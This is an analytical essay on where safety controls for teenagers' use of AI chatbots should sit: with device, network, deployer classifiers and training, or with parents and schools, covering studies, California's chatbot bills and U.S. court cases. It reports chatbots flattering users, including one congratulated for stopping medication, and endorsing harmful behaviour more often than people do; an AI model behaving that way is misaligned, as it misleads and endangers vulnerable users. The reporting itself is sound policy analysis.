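# Where safety controls for AI should sit: with the deployer, or with families and institutions

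## Where a safety control can sit between a company and a child

An AI chatbot is a program that generates replies to messages. Teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork, company and advice, including advice they may not want to ask an adult for. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests how chatbots treat adolescents, cites a finding that nearly one in five teenagers and young adults in the United States use AI for mental health advice.

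Some of what a chatbot writes could harm a child, and more than one party can stop it. The deployer is the company that runs an AI system and offers it to the public, whether or not it trained the underlying model. A guardian is a parent or other adult legally responsible for the child. An institution here means a school, library or similar body that gives people access to an AI system and can set rules for its use. Parents, schools and internet companies argued for two decades over who should run web filters. The argument has returned with the protections for teenagers that chatbot companies introduced in 2025 and 2026, though the technology is different. A control can act in several places, which differ in how much of the conversation it can access and who can turn it on or off.

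### From the phone to the company

Suppose a 14-year-old at home asks a chatbot on a phone how to get through a day without eating. The question could be an early sign of an eating disorder, or it could come from a Muslim teenager on the eve of Ramadan.

The phone is the first place a control can stop a child's message. A guardian can use the phone's parental controls or the app store to refuse the app altogether or close it after an hour's use. These controls register which app is open and for how long, but ordinarily not what the child types. The guardian holds the passcode and can lift them at any time. Software on the phone could in principle do more because the text is still readable there, as Barnes et al. (2016) point out in *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering*, their guidance for internet engineers. They add that a general-purpose tool on the device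 may still block less precisely than an application that does its own blocking.

The message then leaves over the home network. Some internet providers offer a network-level filter, which blocks websites on every device using a home connection and which the customer, usually a parent, can turn on or off. A school runs an equivalent filter on its own network and sets its own rules. The classic filter checks the web address that a device requests against a list, then either passes the request on or drops it. It can also act earlier, by withholding the answer when the phone looks up the numerical address for the chatbot's name. Both methods work from the address. The conversation itself is encrypted, and Barnes et al. list what an intermediary without the key can still see: numerical addresses, port numbers, and the size and timing of the data packets.

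Schools can get around this on laptops they own. Technicians can make the laptop trust the school's own relay, which decrypts and inspects traffic before sending it on. Barnes et al. object that such relays break a guarantee users depend on, since the same administrator could then get into a user's bank account. At home, the more common weakness is that a child can bypass the filter by switching to mobile data.

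Filtering by address worked fairly well for websites. Each web page has its own address and shows much the same text to everybody, so someone can review it once and put it on a list that works for every later visitor. A chatbot uses one address for everything, from algebra help to a question about not eating, and its answers don't exist until the child asks, so nobody can review them beforehand. A network filter can block the whole chatbot or let all of it through, but it cannot filter individual answers. That requires access to the conversation, which in practice nearly always means access to the deployer's computers. Barnes et al. reached a similar view about online services in general, concluding that the best way to block a service is to disable it at the server.

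### On the deployer's computers

When the message arrives, the deployer's systems check whether it came from a minor's account. They rely on an age signal, which is any information used to decide this, such as a stated birthday or a prediction from behaviour. OpenAI, for instance, moves ChatGPT users it judges to be under 18 into a separate version, described in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

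A guardian has a say at this point only if the child's account is linked to the guardian's. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the guardian of a linked teenager can switch off voice conversations, image generation or the memory of earlier chats, and can schedule quiet hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT. These are guardian-configured settings, protections that work only as a parent or institution has set them. The deployer's software applies them with access to the conversation, which the guardian cannot read. The guardian may get a brief alert, for example after trained reviewers have identified a serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating. (Testers for Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discussed such topics openly on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alert.) The teenager cannot change the guardian's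 settings while the accounts are linked, but can unlink them at any time. The guardian then gets a notice, and the alerts stop.

Schools and business customers have their own settings. If the 14-year-old writes from a school workspace, the administrator may have fixed the content safeguards for every member. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* tells members who cannot change them to contact that administrator. The setting works even if the administrator never sees the conversation. A firm that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model goes further and writes its own instructions for the model, which makes it a deployer too.

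The remaining controls belong to the deployer alone. Together they make up server-side enforcement, which is protection the deployer applies on its own computers through instructions, classifiers or the model's training.

Instructions are text that the deployer places ahead of the child's message, usually where the user can't see it. The deployer can rewrite them without retraining the model. Mock and colleagues tested such instructions in 32,555 simulated conversations, in which a language model played teenagers aged 13 to 17 in scenarios written by clinicians. Across 18 chatbots, the answers failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria. When the instructions gave the user's age and told the model to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence, the rate fell to 24.9%. The improvement was very uneven. Failures that fed emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%, while failures to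 respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. The teenagers were simulated, and the tests used developers' interfaces, which may lack layers that a consumer app adds. Still, it is plausible that an instruction can change a chatbot's manner more easily than it can make the model notice something it had overlooked.

A classifier is a separate and often much smaller model that sorts text into categories such as safe and unsafe. It can check the child's question before the main model receives it, and it can check the answer. One version of the classifier in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) checks a reply as it is generated, so the deployer can cut it off partway. Neither the child nor the guardian can switch the classifier on or off. Its weakness is that it assesses only the words it receives. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes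 a user of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, who had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency. When the user later wrote in the code alone, the safety classifier did not flag it.

The last place for a control is the model itself. In training, its developer adjusts the model's numerical parameters until it tends to answer some requests and decline others. This control applies in every conversation, can use the whole text, and cannot be turned off in anyone's settings. It is also hard to specify exactly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), on the company's public document of intended model behaviour, acknowledges that training can lag behind the document, cannot cover every situation and sometimes generalises in unintended ways.

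A guardian's setting inside a chatbot is in effect a request that the deployer carries out. The deployer's computers nearly always enforce any control more specific than blocking the whole app, no matter who chooses the settings. The dispute over where controls should sit is mostly about who makes that choice.

### Floors, defaults and locked defaults

A deployer can give users, guardians and institutions more or less control over a protection. A floor is a protection that none of them can switch off. OpenAI describes hard rules that neither users nor outside developers can override, and a set of Under-18 Principles that adds safeguards for minors. When OpenAI introduced those principles, it said they call for extra care with subjects that include self-harm, sexual roleplay, disordered eating and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. Under such a floor, the question about not eating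 should get a careful answer whatever the child's parents have chosen, though the model can still make mistakes.

A default is the setting that applies unless someone changes it. Quiet hours in ChatGPT are off by default, so they apply only to teenagers whose guardians have linked an account and set a schedule.

A locked default is a protection that is on from the start and that only a guardian, not the child, can relax. ChatGPT's "Reduce sensitive content" setting works this way for teenagers. It makes the model more cautious about graphic violence, risky viral challenges, romantic or violent roleplay and extreme beauty standards. The teenager cannot turn it off, but a linked guardian may be able to, and the other protections for teenagers then stay in place. If the teenager unlinks from the guardian, the setting stays locked because it depends on the account counting as a teenager's. By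 contrast, OpenAI notes that if the guardian had switched off ChatGPT's health feature, unlinking removes that restriction.

### Two ways to be wrong

Every control that judges content makes two kinds of error. It underblocks when it lets through material it should stop, such as fasting tips for a child with an eating disorder. It overblocks when it stops material or restricts people it should leave alone, as when the chatbot refuses to tell the Muslim teenager what to eat before dawn.

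A classifier typically produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score is too high. In the method that *FlexGuard* (2026) applies to existing classifiers, the classifier gives a text one number for "unsafe", *u*, and one for "safe", *s*, and a formula turns the pair into a probability:

p = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ)

The system flags the text if p reaches a threshold t. If the question about not eating scores 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, p is about 0.73, so a strict threshold of 0.5 stops the message and a loose one of 0.8 lets it pass. Lowering t can flag more texts but never removes a flag. With the same classifier, a stricter threshold can therefore reduce misses and increase wrongful flags, but never the reverse.

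In Ash's safety audit, a language model read each of 10,000 conversations four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations that the product's own classifier had missed. In September 2025, one flag out of four was enough to trigger a review, and clinicians received 276 conversations, of which 45 were real cases and 231 were false alarms. In December, the audit required three flags, and clinicians received 68 conversations from another 10,000, of which 35 were real cases and 33 were false alarms. The higher threshold may not explain the whole drop in real cases, since the conversations came from different months. The one-flag rule also achieved less than the totals suggest. Among the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags, Stamatis and colleagues, some of whom work for the company behind Ash, report none in which the chatbot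 had failed to offer crisis help.

Widening the definition of harm has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. *YouthSafe* (2025) tested several classifiers on 2,921 snippets of conversation between young people and chatbots, most of them synthetic. The counts below are calculated from its published rates.

| Classifier | Risky snippets missed, of 1,852 (underblocking) | Safe snippets flagged, of 1,069 (overblocking) |
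|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API, its own list of harms | 1,767 | 8 |
| Aegis-Guard-D, its own list of harms | 1,024 | 132 |
| Aegis-Guard-D, a list written for youth risks | 623 | 242 |
| YouthSafe, trained on youth conversations | 210 | 224 |

When Aegis-Guard-D, an openly available classifier, was given the broader list, it missed about 400 fewer risky snippets but wrongly flagged 110 more safe ones. The last row shows that reducing misses doesn't always increase wrongful flags. Training on the right kind of conversations cut misses by two thirds and also slightly reduced wrongful flags, although the training and test snippets came from the same collection, which makes the result look better than it would on other conversations.

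These figures also understate the problem of overblocking in daily use, because most of the test snippets were risky, unlike most real conversations. Even on Ash, clinicians found signs of suicide risk or self-harm in only 6 of 600 randomly chosen conversations. If 1% of 10,000 conversations were risky, Aegis-Guard-D with the youth list would catch about 66 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 2,240 of the other 9,900. Ordinary homework questions would probably trigger it less often than the test's safe snippets did, so the true number of false flags may be much lower, though it would still far exceed the number of real cases.

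There is also no neutral place to set the threshold. Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in its strict mode and safe in its loose mode. On one public test set, its largest version scored 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two sets had drawn the line between safe and unsafe in different places, as two families would.

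Four questions apply to any control, wherever it sits. The first is who switches it on, because the effect of an optional control is limited by its uptake, the share of eligible households or accounts in which it is on. The second is whether the control reduces harm to the children who have it. The third is what it wrongly blocks, and who loses out as a result. The fourth is how easily a child can circumvent it by changing a setting, an account, a network or a service.

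## The case for putting the deployer in charge

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates films, apps and AI products for families, is among the most prominent groups that want chatbot companies to be mainly responsible for safety. Robbie Torney, who directs its AI programmes, made this case to a United States Senate subcommittee in September 2025. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), Torney called for laws requiring companies to check users' ages, keep minors away from companion features, submit to safety tests and report their failures. Torney also wanted Congress to make companies liable when their systems harm children, and to leave states free to pass their own laws.

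The argument starts from the deployer's access to the conversation. Torney's example was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. He used the paid version, so OpenAI held payment details and, in Torney's view, could have built a way to spot the pattern and contact his family. Access alone did not prevent harm in a later case. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), OpenAI's systems flagged a Canadian user's posts about gun violence and the company banned the account, but it did not alert the police. Eight months later the user, by then 18, killed eight people. OpenAI discovered afterwards that she had opened a second account.

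The deployer can also change the product for everybody at once. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew part of an update to its GPT-4o model four days after release because the chatbot had become too flattering. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) recounts that the chatbot congratulated one user who reported having stopped taking medication. Parents did not have to do anything to get the correction. The faulty update had spread in the same way, so central control also spreads mistakes to everybody.

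Another argument concerns companies' commercial incentives. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member who wrote the stricter of the state's two chatbot bills in 2025, described the technology as "developed with profits in mind, as opposed to our children's well-being". The committee she chairs cites an experiment by Stanford computer scientists in which chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Users trusted the flattering systems more and wanted to keep using them. This is good evidence that companies have a commercial incentive to make chatbots flatter users, though it doesn't establish that any company chose flattery for the revenue.

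Finally, campaigners point to children whose parents are absent, busy or unaware. A setting that a parent has to find tends to protect the children of attentive parents first. Torney and Radesky go further in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, saying that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

### How much parents know

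Torney told the senators that seven in ten teenagers use AI chatbots but only 37% of their parents know it. The 37% figure comes from a 2024 survey, already a year old by the time of the testimony. Common Sense Media's *New Report Shows Students Are Embracing Artificial Intelligence* explains that 37% of parents whose teenager reported using at least one generative AI tool thought the teenager had done so. Axios' *Teens embrace genAI, but parents are out of the loop* (2024) reports that another 23% believed their child had not used AI, which leaves 40% who didn't know.

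Nine days after the hearing, Pew Research Center began a survey of 1,458 American teenagers and their parents. In *What parents say about their teen's AI use*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report that 64% of the teenagers used chatbots, while 51% of parents said theirs did and about three in ten were unsure. The 51% covers all parents, including those whose teenager doesn't use chatbots, so it can't be compared directly with the 37%. But even if every parent who answered yes was right, 13 of every 64 teenage users, or about a fifth, had a parent who did not know. The true share is probably higher, since some of those parents may have been wrong.

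Parents who know their child uses a chatbot may still not know what the child uses it for. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 12% of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, while only 18% of parents said they would be comfortable with that use. Children also often don't tell adults about bad experiences. In a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, Common Sense Media (2026) found that one in six chatbot users had seen inappropriate material, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult.

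Parental attention also varies with income. In the Pew survey, 56% of parents in higher-income households had talked with their teenager about chatbots, compared with 43% in households earning less than $30,000 a year. Talking is only a rough measure of supervision, but the difference supports the worry that optional controls would reach poorer children less often. The 37% figure probably overstates how many parents are unaware now, but the argument holds with a lower number, because a protection that missed even a fifth of teenage users would leave out a great many children.

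### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The campaigners' reasoning resembles an older idea in the economics of accident law. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. In *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, Pardolesi and Tassone describe the aim as minimising the total cost of injuries and precautions, of spreading the risk, and of administering the system.

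The idea differs from the usual test of negligence, which takes its name from the judge Learned Hand. Under that test a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

A court has to estimate all three quantities, which is hard for a new technology. In 1972 Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed the simpler question of which party is best placed to make the comparison and act on it. That party pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, so it has a reason to find the worthwhile precautions itself.

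If a million parents each spent ten minutes a day reading their teenager's chats, they would spend about 61 million hours a year in total and read most of the messages too late to intervene. A deployer can run one classifier over all the messages as they arrive. However, any comparison of the two approaches also has to account for the harmless messages that the classifier would block.

Whether the test picks out the deployer depends on the harm. It clearly does when the chatbot itself writes something dangerous, such as sexual roleplay with a 13-year-old or encouragement to starve. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reviews economic studies of AI liability and reports that developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders, increasingly so as models become more autonomous. However, a deployer that builds its app on another company's model may be unable to correct that model,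 so *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) argues for making the two companies jointly liable.

The case for deployer control is mixed for excessive use. A parent can easily take away the phone at ten o'clock, while the deployer controls how strongly the chatbot encourages users to keep talking. In simulations by Mock and colleagues, one set of instructions greatly reduced failures that fed emotional dependence, with little apparent downside.

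When a child was already suicidal before opening the app, the deployer is probably best placed to notice the signs, but someone nearby has to stay with the child, so the easiest way to prevent harm may be to alert the family. The deployer is poorly placed to judge what counts as harm when families disagree about it, as with questions about contraception or religion, because it doesn't know the household's values or how mature the child is.

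Ben Sperry of the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that takes corporate money, applies the same principle to social media and reaches the opposite conclusion. In *A Coasean Analysis of Online Age-Verification and Parental-Consent Regimes* (2023), he argues that parents and teenagers working together are the least-cost avoiders because they can weigh the benefits and risks of each use. He warns that if the law puts the whole burden on platforms, they may shut teenagers out. But he concedes in Truth on the Market's *Minor Matters in Cyberspace* (2023) that platforms may be the least-cost avoiders "in many instances".

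A chatbot's deployer runs the system that writes the reply, whereas a social network mostly passes on what other people have written, which weakens the comparison between them. The warning about exclusion has more support. Character.AI, which offers companion characters, announced a ban on users under 18 after several lawsuits, including one over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. Torney would see the ban as progress, since Common Sense Media wants minors off such products altogether, but someone who thinks most teenage users benefited would see it as a loss.

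*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also argues from the economics of accidents that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that the rules do not expose to the loss will tend to invest too little in preventing it. Parents already suffer terribly when their child is hurt, but a company with no legal liability may lose very little. This supports adding a duty for the company even where parents could also have helped prevent the harm.

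### California's two bills

California legislators wrote this argument into two rival bills in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one of them, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, on 13 October. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. This definition can include general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

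The law forbids a deployer to run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must be public, and it must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. These duties protect adults as well as children. For users it knows to be minors, the deployer must also:

- disclose that they are talking to an AI;
- remind them at least every three hours to take a break;
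- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. They don't have to estimate how many cases they missed, so a low number could result from either few users in distress or a poor detector.

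An earlier version of the bill would also have acted against chatbots that reward users at unpredictable intervals or encourage more use, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law has no such provision. CalMatters reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, began supporting the bill after late changes, while the campaign groups Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight supported a rival bill.

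That rival was Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, the *Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act* (California Legislature, 2025). It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct. That conduct included encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, offering unsupervised therapy, engaging in erotic exchanges, and putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. From 2027, companies would have had to apply the rules to every user they had not reasonably determined to be an adult. SB 243's duties for minors, by contrast, begin only when the company knows the user's age.

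Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243. He supported its aim, but thought its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban chatbots for minors. He also argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely, and promised a new bill, which the legislature took up in 2026. James Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, called the veto "deeply disappointing", and Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed industry pressure. Nguyễn (2025), in *Gavin Newsom signs law to regulate AI*, cites an estimate by Tech Oversight California that technology companies spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against the state's AI bills.

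Even so, Newsom's reading of the text seems right. A chatbot's answers vary, and a company could hardly show that a bad one was unforeseeable. Opponents gave the example of ordinary weight-loss advice, which might encourage a child's undisclosed eating disorder. A law that required reasonable precautions, or set a maximum failure rate in tests, would have kept the duty on the deployer without demanding near-perfection.

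### Objections and replies

One objection is that a single company's judgment would apply in every home. Campaigners can reply that hardly any parent wants a chatbot to coach a child in self-harm, so a universal rule against it would override few parents' values. That reply works for a short list of grave harms, but Common Sense Media asks for more. Torney testified that no teenager should use any chatbot for mental health support until the models improve dramatically. In the Pew survey, three in ten lower-income parents said they would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support from one, and some of them may know that the alternative is no support at all.

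Profit is also an argument against putting deployers in charge, since a company that gains from longer conversations may do only the minimum to protect users. In a survey of families in the European Union, Common Sense Media (2026) found that only 8% of parents were confident that AI companies were prioritising teenagers' safety. Torney's proposal, however, relies on liability and outside testing, which don't require parents to trust the companies. Lawrence, Frischmann and Sholkoff (2025), in *Tort Liability for Failure to Age Gate*, favour lawsuits against apps that fail to take reasonable age-based precautions, partly because they think courts resist industry pressure better than legislatures do. The changes to SB 243 give that view some support. But lawsuits usually come after an injury, and they may push companies to exclude minors.

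The hardest objection to answer is that a company that must treat children differently has to check the ages of adults too. CCIA (2025) warned in its letter against AB 1064 that companies would resort to intrusive age checks or withhold their chatbots from California. It added that 16- and 17-year-olds have strong free-speech rights. Lawrence and colleagues answer that age can trigger a milder rule than exclusion, such as a protective default or a request for parental consent. Mistakes about age would then matter less, but the company would still need an age signal for every user. SB 243 avoids some of the problem by applying the same suicide protocol to adults and children, so companies can follow it without checking anyone's age. The same approach would not suit sexual content, which many adults want and can legally have.

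## The case for putting families and institutions in charge

Controls set by parents avoid much of that difficulty, because parents already know how old their child is and the company does not have to ask every adult for proof of age. This is one reason some civil-liberties groups, parental-rights advocates and technology companies want families, and the schools and libraries that serve them, to decide how children use chatbots.

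Much of the case for putting families and institutions in charge comes from the debate over the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill to keep under-18s off AI companions, which are chatbots designed to simulate a relationship. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously in April 2026, according to *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF. The paper objects to "cutting parents out of the equation". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticizes the bill for having no option for parental consent.

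### What a parent can judge

A parent usually knows whether their 14-year-old is steady or fragile, and what else is going on in the child's life. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gives examples of families who might want what the GUARD Act restricts. An isolated teenager could practise conversation with an AI companion, or a parent on military deployment could set up an AI storyteller for a younger child. Cato adds the example of children with disabilities such as autism. These cases are imagined and aren't evidence that companions help such children, but they show why one rule for everybody under 18 will fit some families badly.

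Families also differ in values, so no single answer about contraception or religion will suit them all. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* concludes that parents, not Congress, should decide which AI products suit their children.

The remaining arguments concern people outside the household. If one family restricts a chatbot, the neighbours can go on using it without showing ID. Reason warns that compulsory age checks would expose adults' identity data to theft and surveillance, and EFF notes that millions of Americans have no current government ID or account at a major bank.

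Some companies use similar language. OpenAI's 2025 announcement of its parental controls, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, described them as helping families "decide what works best in their home". A deployer has its own reason to like this arrangement, since a parent who chose the settings may share the blame when something goes wrong.

Parents can know their child well without knowing what the child does with a chatbot, which weakens the argument from parental knowledge. The Pew survey suggested that many parents of teenage users don't even know that their child uses one.

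### Offering parents a choice or requiring one

People who want parents in charge disagree about whether the law should make companies build the controls. The *CHATBOT Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in April 2026 by Republican Ted Cruz, Democrat Brian Schatz and two colleagues, would require this. A child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account. A teenager would need a parent's verifiable consent, and the parent could later disable the account by withdrawing it.

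In a family account, the parent could limit the teenager's time, turn off rewards and notifications, decide how long the chatbot remembers personal details, and read "a full record of the conversations". If the parent consented but didn't open a family account, the company would have to lock the time limits and similar settings at their most protective level, and the parent could relax them only by opening a family account.

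The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the CHATBOT Act, promising in *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* to put "parents, not Big Tech, in charge". The bill's supporters range from the American Federation of Teachers to the conservative America First Policy Institute.

EFF opposes this bill as well. Writing for EFF in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) argues that the bill would impose the same monitoring system on families who supervise in very different ways, and on 17-year-olds as well as young children. The bill also gives up part of the privacy advantage. It expressly does not require age verification, but it would hold a company responsible if the company should have known from the circumstances that a user was a minor. Mullin expects companies to respond by checking ages, and they would also need some way to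 confirm that the consenting adult is the teenager's parent. Because consent is compulsory, the company has to work out which users need a parent's consent, whereas with an optional setting it would need information only from the families who want to use it.

### Filters as the less restrictive alternative

In the United States, one argument for parental control is constitutional. The First Amendment limits how far the government may restrict adults' speech to protect children, so it matters whether parents could provide the same protection themselves.

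The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 made it a crime to post material "harmful to minors" on the web for commercial purposes, punishable by up to six months in prison and a $50,000 fine. A publisher could defend itself by showing that it had restricted minors' access, for instance by requiring a credit card. Web publishers and civil-liberties groups sued. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to keep the law on hold until a trial.

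The Court applied strict scrutiny, its most demanding test, because the law restricted speech based on its content. The government had to show that no less restrictive means would serve the law's purpose as well, and the challengers proposed filters as an alternative. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that filters impose "selective restrictions on speech at the receiving end, not universal restrictions at the source". With filters, adults without children would not have to identify themselves, and parents could turn the filter off for their own use.

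Kennedy thought filters might also work better. An American law could hardly reach foreign sites, which one witness estimated held 40% of the harmful material, but filters could block them. A commission set up by Congress scored two kinds of filter at 7.4 and 6.5 for effectiveness, and two kinds of age check at 5.9 and 5.5.

The majority had little evidence that filters worked well. Nobody had given the trial court figures on how often filters made mistakes. The government still lost at this stage because it carried the burden of proof. It never met that burden, and the act never took effect.

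Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that filters were not an alternative to the law, because parents could already buy them and children were still seeing pornography. He objected that filters let some pornography through, blocked innocent pages, cost about $40, and depended on parents who were willing and able to supervise. More than 28 million school-age children had both parents, or their only parent, in the workforce. Kennedy replied that Congress could promote filters to parents and encourage schools and libraries to use them, and that courts should not presume that well-informed parents will fail to act. As a matter of policy, Breyer's point about supervision seems stronger, because filters don't protect children whose parents don't use them.

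The law changed in June 2025, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. By six votes to three, the justices upheld a Texas requirement that websites verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. A trial judge had blocked the requirement, partly because Texas could have encouraged parents to install filters instead. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had joined Kennedy's opinion in 2004, wrote for the majority.

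Thomas reasoned that children have no right to see material that is obscene for them, and that adults have a right to see it but not to avoid an age check. He therefore considered the burden on adults incidental and applied a milder test, intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The law need not be the least restrictive option, so Texas could choose age checks even if parents' filters worked as well or better.

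The majority left *Ashcroft* in place. Thomas distinguished it by arguing that the 1998 act worked as a ban, since prosecutors could charge a publisher who had checked every visitor's age, and the publisher would then have to prove in court that it had done so. He added that the older case relied on facts from 1999, when only two in five American households had internet access at home. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, stressed that the Constitution often protects this material for adults even where it doesn't for children.

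After *Paxton*, the existence of parental controls probably no longer prevents a state from requiring age checks for sexually explicit chatbots. But *Paxton* depends on the material being obscene for minors, and most of what teenagers ask chatbots for, such as help with algebra, grief or contraception, is not. If courts treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech, a law requiring adults to prove their age for such help would probably still face the stricter test, and its opponents could again point to parental controls.

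### What 24 parents asked for

Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 about the control they would want. The researchers used a small language model to generate 160 exchanges, each a child's question and a chatbot's reply. They cut these to 66, which four other parents rated for realism and for how much they would worry. The final 12 were exchanges those four parents found realistic but mostly disagreed about.

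The children's messages ranged from "I love you" to how to start a small fire in a bedroom without getting caught. In more than half of the exchanges, the chatbot had already refused or discouraged the child. Each parent reviewed as many exchanges as they could in a 45-minute session, so only 13 to 16 parents saw most of them.

The child's question often worried parents more than the chatbot's reply. Twenty of the 24 feared that a question showed the child had harmful intentions, such as wanting to humiliate a classmate. Thirteen thought that a reply had missed what the child meant. When the chatbot refused to explain how to open a door without a key, for example, some parents wanted it to ask why the child needed to know.

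Ten criticised how a reply handled the subject, mostly because it showed too little awareness of risk. Eight found a reply unsuited to a child's age, usually because it was too complicated, and seven worried about its emotional effect. Five feared that the chatbot would suggest dangerous ideas, five that children would come to depend on it, and five that a determined child would get past its safeguards.

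The parents wanted five kinds of moderation, and most wanted several of them.

| What the chatbot should do | Parents, of 24 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the child's understanding | 19 | Explain that a locked door is usually locked for a reason |
| Investigate and empathise | 17 | Ask a child who wants perfect marks what is proving difficult |
| Defer to human support | 16 | Suggest a parent, another trusted adult or a helpline |
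| Refuse, or remove part of the reply | 14 | Decline to write a realistic story about hurting someone |
| Match the child's age | 9 | Replace "asphyxiation" with a simpler word |

Twenty parents wanted an alert when the system flagged something worrying. Thirteen wanted to be able to read full transcripts afterwards, and eight wanted summaries. One wanted to sit beside the child. Parents of younger children asked for transcripts more often, while parents of older ones tended to prefer alerts.

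The interviews support the claim that families differ, since parents chose different combinations of moderation even for the same exchange. But the researchers had selected exchanges that divided parents, so the study can't show how often parents disagree in general. It also gives little support to the idea that households could manage without the deployer. Almost everything in the table happens inside the chatbot's replies, which the deployer controls, and switches for voice, memory or quiet hours have little effect on the content of those replies.

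The sample was only 24 parents, ten of whom the researchers recruited in person on and around a university campus, so the counts can't represent parents in general. Showing parents a series of troubling examples may also have made them more worried than they would be at home. Single replies don't show dangers that build up over time, as in Adam Raine's months of confiding in ChatGPT. Driscoll and colleagues interviewed no children and did not test whether the moderation that parents wanted would protect anyone.

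### When guardian and child want different things

The case for parental control depends on guardians acting in the child's interest. Most try to, but a teenager can have good reasons to keep a conversation from them. A few parents in the interviews worried that a child might ask a chatbot something the child would hide from an adult, but some teenagers ask a chatbot because of that privacy.

Parental control can conflict with a teenager's access to information about sexuality. In *Ashcroft*, the law's opponents feared it would restrict a guide to using condoms and an online message board for gay teenagers, though Breyer thought the act covered neither. A parent's filter can block both, and the First Amendment offers no remedy because it restrains the government, not parents. Filters may therefore restrict a gay 16-year-old whose parents disapprove more than a duty on publishers would, even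 if they restrict adults less.

Family control is most dangerous when a child faces violence at home. A girl whose father hits her might ask a chatbot whether this is normal and who she could call. If her father held the family account that the CHATBOT Act describes, he could read the question. EFF warns that outsiders could obtain such records through a hacked account or a family dispute, but here the danger is her father, who is entitled to read them. The standard advice to talk to a parent could also harm her. Ten parents in the interviews wanted the chatbot to refer children to their family, while seven wanted it to suggest other sources of support.

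The United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child addressed these conflicts in its General Comment No. 25 (2021), which applies the convention on children's rights to the digital world. The committee asks that parents' monitoring be proportionate and suit the child's evolving capacities. It warns that careless monitoring may stop a child from reaching a helpline or looking up sensitive information, and it would let children use online counselling services without a parent's consent. The comment does not bind the United States, which has never ratified the convention, but it offers a reasonable standard. Giving parents the same right to read everything at every age until 18 would be hard to reconcile with that standard.

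Monitoring may also tell parents less than they expect. In a 2000 study of 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents, the psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr found that parents knew about their children's lives mainly from what the children chose to tell them, not from surveillance. Teenagers who told their parents more also got into less trouble. This doesn't prove that openness prevents trouble, because teenagers with little to hide may talk more freely. But it suggests that a parent who reads every chat could lose a better source of information if the child stops talking. Driscoll and colleagues cite other research in which heavy restriction made it harder for children to learn to manage their own use.

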